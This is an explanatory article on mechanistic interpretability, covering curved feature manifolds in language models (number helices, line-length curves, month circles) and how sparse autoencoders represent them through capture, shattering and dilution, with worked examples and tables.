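To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first number, inserted a reconstruction of the right number's activation, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The table gives the best result across all layers.

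| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the whole activation. It does better than the principal components, even though those are chosen to capture as much variation as possible. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility does not explain the result. The principal components do better on division, multiplication and the small equation, so number representations contain something the helix leaves out.

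It isn't obvious that the helix is a single feature. If all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, knowing whether a number is even doesn't help predict its remainder after division by 5. The parts with periods 2 and 5 would therefore count as separate features under Engels and colleagues' definition if they occurred without the other parts. The circle with period 10 connects them, because a number's position on it depends on both whether the number is even and its remainder after division by 5.

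*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a curve that represents how many characters the current line of text has. Some training text has a fixed line width, so a model must predict line breaks to predict that text well. To do this, it must track the current line's length, compare it with the usual width and check whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this, using prose that they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

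When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). A probe can succeed on such a curve because it needs only one combination of coordinates that rises steadily with the count, even if the curve twists in other directions.

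Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's error where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues also edited the character count within this subspace on a 42-character line where the next word was "aluminum", which changed whether the model predicted that word or a line break.

The curve's shape helps the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying each by a matrix and taking a dot product. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. One head's matrices raise the similarity to almost 1 between a width and a count slightly below it, so the head responds most when the line is nearly full. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the dot product would multiply the two,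 and the result would grow with the count instead of peaking near the edge.

The output of one such head is still ambiguous, since it is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads rotate the curve by different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real data, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

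A helix may describe such a curve only over part of its range. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealized helix fits a base model's character counts with an R² of 0.69 between 20 and 150 characters, but only 0.18 between 20 and 300. Fine-tuning the model towards the ideal helix raised the R² for the shorter range to 0.93. But a closer fit evidently doesn't guarantee better counting, since this model's line breaks were off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for a version fine-tuned on the task itself, which had an R² of only 0.73.

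### Surfaces, and the missing sphere

Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds more broadly in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentence templates that varied only one concept, such as day, age, temperature or colour, and plotted the principal components of the activations at layer 19. Each concept produced a smooth shape with similar values close together. Colours formed a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as a second dimension.

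They also moved activations gradually between the average positions of different values, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the related output tokens changed smoothly. This shows that the positions affect the output, but for two neighbouring days it is weak evidence of a curve, because blending two unrelated directions could also shift the output gradually from one answer to the other. A path from Monday to Wednesday that passed through Tuesday would be stronger evidence.

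The colour bowl, like a sphere, is a two-dimensional surface in three dimensions, but it has an open edge. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes geographic representations as curved sheets too, and finds that representations of American states vary slowly across the map. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) cites earlier reports of tori and rolled-up sheets in language models. None of these studies reports a feature whose values cover a sphere.

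Spheres also appear in this literature in other roles. Modell and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, which puts all of them on a high-dimensional sphere whatever they represent. In a simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, points on an ordinary sphere attracted their neighbours and repelled the rest, and they settled into a one-dimensional loop shaped like the seam of a baseball. If a trained model does have a spherical feature, location on the globe is a likely candidate, but texts mention some regions far more often than others, which could distort or tear the shape.

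### Where the curvature comes from

Modell and colleagues ask what distance along a manifold means. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction and that the mapping from values to directions is continuous, as is its inverse. The manifold must then have the same topology as the set of values, so a cyclic quantity gives a loop and a quantity with two ends gives an open curve, though either may bend.

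They then assume that, for nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of the two directions is g(d²), where g is a decreasing function and g(0) = 1. The squared distance between two unit vectors with this similarity is 2 − 2g(d²), which is about −2g′(0)d² for small d. Each short step along the manifold is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. Adding up short steps gives their theorem that lengths along the manifold match lengths in the feature up to a choice of unit, although straight-line distances through the surrounding space need not match.

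For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the loop and distance in the calendar had a correlation of 0.97. The evidence from colours was weaker. The twentieth-century years in GPT-2 lay along their curve in almost perfect order, but their spacing did not match the calendar. Modell and colleagues then measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the gap between 1990 and 1999 is almost five times the gap between 1900 and 1909. A finer scale for recent years is plausible in a model trained on web text, but Modell and colleagues chose it after calendar distance had failed to fit, so it needs a test on other data. They also found that the weekday and month loops bend noticeably in a third dimension, which the flat plots by Engels and colleagues could not show.

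The theorem does not explain why a model would have such distances, but Karkada and colleagues trace them to the statistics of text. Word-embedding models learn only from how often words occur near each other, and with enough dimensions the dot products of their vectors reproduce a table of co-occurrence scores. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with neighbouring seasons and 0 with the opposite season. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. With these dot products, the vectors for neighbouring seasons must be perpendicular and those for opposite seasons must point in opposite directions, so the seasons form a square, in order.

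The scores in this example depend only on how far apart two seasons are, and never on which seasons they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and show that it approximately holds for months in Wikipedia. If the scores also fall off exponentially with distance, the vector for a word at position x on the cycle is proportional to

a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

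aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where x runs from −1 to 1 over one full cycle and σ sets how quickly the scores fall. The amplitudes aₙ shrink as n grows, so the first two principal components show a circle and the later ones add ripples. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open, rippled curve instead. These shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and they also matched the internal representations of a large language model.

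Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the table, and surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of such words were enough to put the months in order, but number words were not.

So a model could learn a month circle without needing to do arithmetic on months, which fits the finding that GPT-2 has the circle but fails at such arithmetic. But the proofs cover only word embeddings, and the theory does not yet describe how a language model adjusts its representations to context. In one of Karkada and colleagues' examples, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

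Features may also curve partly because curvature is useful to the model. If Claude stored 150 character counts along a straight line, it would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Normalization would make this worse, because a straight line covers at most 180 degrees when seen from the origin. Bending the line through extra dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while their vectors stay similar in length. It also lets a later layer compute more with a single weighted sum. For example, if years lie on a straight line, the sum can only rise or fall with the year, but if another coordinate holds the year's square, the sum can peak at 1945. This explanation is compatible with the statistical one, because training could start with the shape that co-occurrence statistics produce and then refine it. The geometry of correlated features in superposition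 can also produce ordered circles.

### What "linear" leaves out

Whether a circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. A circle contradicts the strongest form of the hypothesis, that every feature has one dimension, and Kantamneni and Tegmark present their helix as evidence against this form. Chris Olah had already defined linearity differently in Anthropic's July 2024 notes, as features adding together and scaling with intensity. A multi-dimensional feature can meet that definition, and the weekday circle seems to. When a sentence mentions Monday and tax law, the model's activations can contain the sum of a point on the circle and a direction for tax law, and a stronger mention of Monday can lengthen Monday's vector without changing its angle.

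The sum of two values of the same circular feature does not represent both values. Monday at (1, 0) plus Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) gives (0.78, 0.97), which has the same angle as Tuesday. A model that represents both days at one token must therefore keep them separate, for example in different subspaces. Ordinary sparse directions don't have this problem, since a reader can usually tell when two are active together.

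In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel argues that even if SAEs were perfect, with every latent clearly labelled and every activation exactly reconstructed, the list of labels would not explain why the weekdays are in order. Superposition requires only that feature directions be nearly perpendicular, so on that account it hardly matters where each one lies. If we shuffled the directions among the same features, the sparse code would work just as well, but a model that relies on the order would not. Mendel thinks the SAE's decoder matrix would not help either, because it would give us the positions without an understanding of them.

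The multi-dimensional version of superposition answers part of this objection by treating the weekday circle as one feature and the order of the days as its internal structure. Karkada and colleagues also explain where the order comes from. Mendel anticipates the defence that correlations between features determine everything that matters about their positions, but he thinks this would still leave structure such as the order of the weekdays unexplained. More broadly, he suspects that circles are only the easiest case to notice. They fit in a flat plot, and researchers already knew to look for them from small networks trained on modular addition, so there could be much more structure in shapes nobody has thought to plot.

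The evidence for this is mixed. Since Mendel's post, researchers who start with an ordered variable have repeatedly found a smooth shape for it. But Engels and colleagues, whose earlier unsupervised search gave Mendel his weekday example, found few clear cases among 1,000 groups. Nearly all the manifolds above represent variables such as dates, numbers, colours and places, for which we know in advance which values should be neighbours. Modell and colleagues point out that their tests need this kind of starting guess, which we may not have for a feature like emotion.

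## How a sparse dictionary represents a curved manifold

Each SAE latent can only add some amount of one fixed direction, so an SAE has to reconstruct a curved manifold from straight pieces. It can do this in more than one way, and the solution it learns determines how many latents the manifold takes up and how often each one fires.

### Covering a circle

Suppose a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that x = (cos θ, sin θ). The simplest dictionary has an antipodal pair of latents for each axis:

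z₁ = ReLU(cos θ), z₂ = ReLU(−cos θ)

z₃ = ReLU(sin θ), z₄ = ReLU(−sin θ)

x̂ = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(−1, 0) + z₃(0, 1) + z₄(0, −1) = x

The reconstruction is exact. At most two latents are active at any point, and each is active on half the circle.

Another dictionary could space n directions evenly around the circle and use only the one nearest to each point. For a point at an angle φ from that direction, the best activation is cos φ, which leaves an error of length sin φ. The nearest direction is never more than π/n away, so the worst error is sin(π/n), which is 0.43 for 7 directions and 0.05 for 63.

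The table compares these dictionaries for a circular feature present on 40% of tokens. The last column gives the average loss on those tokens, where the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times the total activity.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Density of each latent | Worst error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 latents along the axes | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.127 |
| 7 latents, nearest only | 1 | 5.7% | 0.43 | 0.161 |
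| 63 latents, nearest only | 1 | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.101 |

The same circle appears as four dense latents in the first row and as 63 sparse ones in the last. Sorting latents by density would make the circle look like a dense signal in one dictionary and like many narrow, rare features in the other. A latent's density therefore depends on both how often the feature occurs and how the dictionary divides it up.

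The 63 latents also have a lower loss than the four, even though the four rebuild the circle perfectly. With four latents, the two active ones have an average total activity of 4/π, or 1.27, while with 63, a single latent close to the point needs only about 1. A penalty on the number of active latents would favour the larger set too. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this in SAEs that they trained on a circle. With 8 and then 24 latents instead of 4, each latent covered a narrower arc and the loss fell slightly. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

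The network itself may already divide a manifold in this way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson point to a vision model in which about ten neurons each respond to curves in a particular range of orientations, although two neurons, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, could have represented the same thing. They also report "emergent discretization" in a toy network with features arranged around a circle, but call the results extremely preliminary. If language models do this too, many latents on one manifold could partly reflect the model's own units.

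### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give a general account of these solutions. They assume that an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active on the current input:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Only a few features contribute to any one sum, as in the multi-dimensional version of superposition, but here each feature's values also lie on a manifold. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line from the origin), the formula reduces to the ordinary sparse sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use this model because it lets them define success exactly, and they don't claim that real networks work this way.

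An SAE "captures" a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it to within some error ε. The group can have at most k latents, where k is the number of dimensions that the manifold spans (two for a circle, three for a sphere). Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under three conditions:

1. Some group of k decoder directions spans exactly the manifold's subspace.
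2. No two decoder directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity as large as 1/(2k − 1), ignoring its sign.
3. The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with little error.

Then an ideal encoder that uses this dictionary captures the manifold, with an error of about the same size as the SAE's.

For a circle, the second condition requires the absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions to be below 1/3, so the lines along them must be more than about 70 degrees apart. The 63-latent dictionary fails because neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Even the four-latent dictionary fails, because opposite directions have a similarity of −1. The proof allows negative coefficients, so it doesn't need opposite directions, and two latents are enough for a circle. It also assumes an encoder that picks latents one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining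 error, whereas an ordinary SAE computes all its latents in a single step. So the theorem shows that a good dictionary makes compact solutions available, but it doesn't show that training an SAE will produce one.

When the group is larger than k, different latents can represent different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms of it. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, with little overlap. A shattered weekday circle might have one latent for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Monday might activate five latents, three of which are also active for Tuesday. Each region then has several latents with much the same function, and the group can have ten times as many latents as the manifold has dimensions.

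To see when each of these occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds. They used eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) with six variants each, and placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

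With very few active latents, the SAEs split the manifolds among latents that had no consistent grouping. With somewhat more, a compact group of latents spanned each manifold, and with many, the representation became diluted. The best number is uncertain because the capture score was highest with about four active latents, while the patterns of joint activity were clearest with 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to explain, because the four manifolds in a typical data point span about ten dimensions in total.

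The test is also easier than a real model would be. The 48 manifolds span about 126 dimensions in total, so they could fit into 128 dimensions without sharing any. Random placement makes their subspaces overlap, but a language model presumably has to represent far more features per dimension.

### Weekdays, years and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they had found smooth shapes for concepts such as days and colours. Three were the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK designs. The others were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens rather than for each token, and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the researchers analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

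For each manifold, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one by one, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the selected latents explained. If an SAE had captured the manifold, the explained variance would level off at about k latents. On average it kept rising well past k, so they place current SAEs in the dilution regime.

The measure may account for part of the excess. If an SAE represented a circle with the four latents above, any two of them would rebuild only half of the circle's variance, so the SAE would not reach its best score at two latents. We should therefore expect even a very compact SAE to need about 2k latents. That could explain a factor of two, but not groups many times larger than the manifold's dimension.

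Individual latents look much like neurons that respond to a limited range of some quantity. Neuroscientists call a plot of a neuron's response against that quantity a tuning curve. Bhalla and colleagues drew these curves for 199 different years and found that most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit of the year, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. The year 1987 would activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. Such a code could identify 200 years with 30 latents, 10 for the digits and 20 for the decades.

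A last-digit latent is only loosely a tile, since it fires at points spread along the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as a helix. If the helix turns once every ten years, years with the same last digit lie on the same side of it, and one direction can pick them all out.

Researchers can label each of these latents accurately and still miss the manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire summarizes its work, describes two latents at opposite ends of the temperature curve. One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other's label is about extreme heat. A reader could not tell from either label that the two latents belong to one continuous scale.

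Steering with a single latent is also unreliable if the latent covers only part of a curve. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and a latent's direction points towards Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Adding that direction to Monday at strength 1 gives (1.62, 0.78), which is only halfway to Tuesday in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. A greater strength brings the angle closer to Tuesday's but moves the point even further off the circle.

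Manifolds could also help explain why SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents. As with dense signals, several sets of directions can reconstruct the same shape equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the activations on points from a single manifold matched well. This suggests that the SAEs had learned the same shapes but divided them up differently.

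### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many latents, we have to find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues infer this from which latents are active at the same time. They record only whether each latent is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j after accounting for all the other latents. A positive coupling means the two tend to fire together, a negative one means they tend to exclude each other, and zero means neither gives any further information about the other.

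With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln( P(both) · P(neither) / (P(only i) · P(only j)) )

If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and are independent, they fire together on 0.01% of tokens and J is 0. If they instead fire together on 0.5% of tokens, J is 1.32, and if they fire together on 0.001%, J is −0.58.

The negative couplings matter because the latents of a shattered manifold rarely fire together. A method that looked only for joint activity would treat the Monday and Thursday latents as unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues ignore the sign of the coupling when they form groups, so they link latents that strongly exclude each other as well as latents that often fire together. But latents can exclude each other for other reasons, as those for Python code and sonnets would, so they then check that each group's activations vary mainly in a few dimensions.

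The signs of the couplings then indicate which regime a group is in. Capture should produce mostly positive couplings, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. But this rule relies on the theorem's assumption that coefficients can be negative. In the four-latent circle, the two latents on each axis exclude each other while latents on different axes fire together, so a compact ReLU solution would also produce a mixture, and we would have to use the size of the group to distinguish it from dilution.

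Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar decoder directions, but similar directions don't reliably indicate a shared manifold. Latents that capture the same manifold may be nearly perpendicular, like the two axes of a circle, and latents that tile distant parts of it can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that the other does) separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not separate them.

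That comparison covers only nine latents, which the researchers chose because they already knew the manifolds. It also suggests that most of the benefit comes from using joint activity rather than from the Ising model in particular, since the much simpler conditional probability worked about as well.

They then ran the procedure on a BatchTopK SAE without specifying what to look for. The procedure recovered the manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a shape that nobody had described before, which seems to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. This partly answers the complaint that researchers only find manifolds they already expect.

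Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call recovery of this kind "possible but unreliable". Many latents respond to several things at once, which blurs the pattern of joint activity, and the groups can only be as good as the SAE's division of the manifold. They also expect the clearest groups under capture and shattering, but conclude that real SAEs are mostly in the dilution regime. When latents are rare, it takes a lot of text to tell exclusion from chance, because two independent latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens would fire together only once in a million tokens on average. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround until dictionaries can represent manifolds directly. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tries this in vision models by learning directions in blocks, and the concepts it recovers typically have two to four dimensions.

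### Tiling and dictionary size

The circle example raises a concern about larger dictionaries. If adding latents to a common manifold keeps reducing the loss, a wider SAE might use its extra latents for ever finer tiles instead of for rare features. Michaud and colleagues turned this into an allocation problem. Feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs, the SAE gives it nᵢ latents, and its remaining loss when present is Lᵢ(nᵢ). Training should then minimize

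p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

while the nᵢ add up to the width of the dictionary, N. This assumes that every latent serves just one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

An ordinary one-dimensional feature needs only one latent, so if all features were like this, a wider SAE would find more of them, starting with the most common. But a wider SAE can also use its extra latents to tile a manifold more finely. Suppose a manifold is present on 10% of tokens, and one more tile reduces the loss on those tokens by 0.00002. The average reduction across all tokens is then 0.000002. A latent for a new feature that appears once in a million tokens could reduce the average loss by at most about half as much, so training would favour the tile.

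Michaud and colleagues model when tiling manifolds takes up too many of a dictionary's latents. They assume that feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), where i is the feature's rank, and that each feature's loss falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is larger than α, adding latents to a manifold soon reduces the loss less than using them for new features, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's width, N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only 25 times as many features. Even one manifold can take up most of the latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

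Neither exponent is known for real models. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the latents' firing frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues infer from this an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so slopes this shallow would seem to make α negative, which would put SAEs in the safe regime. They also warn that tiling itself could distort these frequencies.

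To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, whose points were all the same distance from the origin, β was about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis, as in the four-latent circle. They consider this the strongest argument against the concern, because real features, such as the weekday circle, vary in strength.

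This is probably because of how the encoder works. A ReLU latent fires when the activation vector extends far enough along the latent's direction, which depends on the vector's length as well as its angle. Suppose a latent's threshold makes it fire within 30 degrees of its direction for vectors of length 1. At length 2 it would fire within 64 degrees, and at length 0.5 it would never fire, so the arc it covers changes with length. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold and keeps the latents with the largest readings. Doubling the vector's length doubles every reading, so the order of the readings stays the same. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so TopK SAEs might still tile features that vary in strength. In Bhalla and colleagues' plots of the weekdays, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle.

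Fine tiling should give many latents a near-duplicate direction, so Michaud and colleagues also looked for such latents in real dictionaries. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.97. In the one SAE they examined, all of those neighbours were dead, never firing in over 250 million tokens. In SAEs of a vision model, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, though these may just have been duplicates. This test would miss coarser tiling, since even 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of only 0.966 to their neighbours.

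Michaud and colleagues therefore leave open whether SAEs waste much of their width on manifolds. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) approaches the issue through reconstruction error. It analyses 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and estimates the intrinsic dimension and curvature of each layer's activations. Dimension and curvature together predicted how quickly the error fell with width better than layer depth alone did, even in held-out blocks of layers.

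In real layers, dimension and curvature tend to rise together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds where the two varied independently. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. Curvature adds error because any small set of active latents can only reconstruct points in a flat subspace. A circle fits inside a plane, so two active latents can reconstruct all of it, but if a surface bends through more dimensions than there are active latents, the SAE has to approximate it with flat patches. Geometry therefore limits how much a wider dictionary can reduce the error, but we can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether the additional latents went to common manifolds or to rare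 features.

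## Joint codes spread over many directions

An SAE can represent a year with two latents, one for the last digit and one for the decade. A network's own representation could work the same way with many more parts, as a joint distributed code. Each direction in such a code contributes to a large share of the values, so a researcher who examines one direction alone may find no meaning in it.

Superposition gives each feature its own direction, whereas a joint code reuses the same few directions in different combinations.

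### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls the reuse of directions "composition" and argues that the word "distributed" hides how much composition differs from superposition. He compares the two using Thorpe's 1989 example of coloured shapes, which shows how groups of neurons, each either on or off, might encode objects.

Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A local code has 16 neurons, one for each object, and only one is on at a time. A sparse code, which Thorpe called "semi-local", has eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two are on for each object. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off values form 16 patterns, one for each object.

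Olah thinks the last two codes use different strategies, though all these codes may seem to lie on one scale from local to distributed. The eight-neuron code uses composition, because green and square each have their own neuron and can combine freely. He calls the four-neuron code "maximal superposition". Its features are the 16 whole objects, whose patterns overlap.

The two strategies draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. They can represent ten properties that occur in any combination, or 1,024 items that never occur together, but not 1,024 items that combine freely. Sparse features fall in between because most combinations of them almost never occur, which leaves patterns free to represent more features.

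The choice of code also affects what a later neuron can compute with one weighted sum. With the local code, a later neuron can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. It can't do this with the eight-neuron code, because the sums for the two wanted objects have the same total as the sums for the two unwanted objects. Both totals combine the weights for black, white, circle and triangle, so no threshold can separate the pairs.

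Olah also points out that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on the local code by adding up the neurons for all the red objects, even though nothing in that code represents red itself. A successful probe for an attribute is therefore weak evidence that a code is compositional.

### Ten variables and 1,024 items

Suppose a network represents 1,024 items with ten variables, each equal to +1 or −1:

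x = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + b₁₀v₁₀

The directions vᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, and each item has its own pattern of signs. Every variable is "on" (+1) for half the items, so learning its value still leaves 512 candidates. The vectors for two items that differ in one variable have a dot product of 9 − 1 = 8. Every vector has length √10, so the cosine similarity of these two is 0.8.

A later neuron can still pick out one item. If its weights match that item's pattern, the weighted sum is 10 for that item and at most 8 for any other, so a threshold of 9 works. But no linear threshold can compute the code's parity, meaning whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Each variable is +1 in exactly half of the 512 even items and half of the 512 odd items. Any weighted sum therefore averages zero over each group, so no threshold can separate them.

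An SAE can describe these vectors with an antipodal pair of latents for each variable, or it can divide the variables into groups and use a separate latent for each combination of signs within a group. Every dictionary in the table reconstructs all 1,024 vectors exactly.

| Variables per group | Latents | Active latents | Density of each latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
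| 2 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 7.07 |
| 5 | 64 | 2 | 3.1% | 4.47 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | 3.16 |

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 1.0 for the first dictionary and 0.32 for the last. A penalty on the number of active latents would also favour the last dictionary, which has one active latent where the first has ten. A wide enough SAE should therefore turn ten dense variables into 1,024 sparse latents. The last dictionary's encoder needs a suitable threshold, because an item produces a value of 3.16 on its own latent and 2.53 on those of its nearest neighbours.

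The first two rows have the same width, so the sparsity penalty can keep the SAE from representing each variable separately even when the SAE has no room for 1,024 latents. With 20 latents, the penalty is lower when each latent represents a combination of two variables, such as "b₁ and b₂ are both +1", than when each represents a single variable.

In Olah's terms, the first dictionary describes the vectors as a composition of ten features, and the last describes the same vectors as 1,024 features in superposition. The first description is better if later layers use the variables separately, for example one for whether a noun is plural and another for whether it is animate. The last is better if the network assigned the patterns to items arbitrarily, because then no single variable means anything. We can't tell which description is better without looking at what the network does with the vectors.

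The merged dictionary works partly because the variables have fixed strengths. If each variable's strength also varied independently, a single latent could no longer reconstruct an item exactly, because it can only scale the whole pattern up or down. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features, that the feature directions are sufficiently distinct, and that the strengths vary richly within each combination of features. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the kind they consider can reconstruct the vectors exactly with fewer than K active latents, and a dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once. The ten-variable code doesn't satisfy the assumption about strengths because it consists of only 1,024 separate points.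 *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a related theorem, which also assumes sparse codes, on when two trained SAEs must nearly agree.

### Rotating a dense subspace

A different problem arises when dense variables take a continuous range of values. Suppose a model always stores two independent variables, a and b, along perpendicular directions, and both follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Their joint density is

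p(a, b) ∝ exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. As we saw with dense latents, more than one pair of directions can reconstruct the same two signals. In the Gaussian case, no other statistic of the activations can identify the true axes either, however much data we collect.

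A linear probe can perform well whether a feature lies in one latent or is spread over many, so its performance doesn't tell us which is the case. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder. If we rotate the autoencoder's latents, a linear probe that can use all of them does equally well, because its weights can rotate too. Only a probe restricted to a few latents can perform differently after the rotation.

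The distribution of non-Gaussian variables does contain information about the true axes, but a sparsity penalty may favor the wrong ones. The table gives the average total activity needed to represent a and b with antipodal pairs of latents, first along the true axes and then along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Each variable has variance 1 in every case.

| Distribution of a and b | True axes | Rotated axes |
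|---|---|---|
| Zero on 90% of tokens, otherwise ±3.16 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Uniform | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Always ±1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The penalty favours the true axes for sparse variables, no particular axes for Gaussian ones, and the wrong axes for variables that are flatter than a Gaussian. Independent component analysis, an older method, looks for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. It can use both sparse and flat distributions, so it could recover the true axes in every row except the Gaussian one. But when a direction collects small contributions from many unrelated features, the distribution along it tends towards a Gaussian, so this case may be common in real models.

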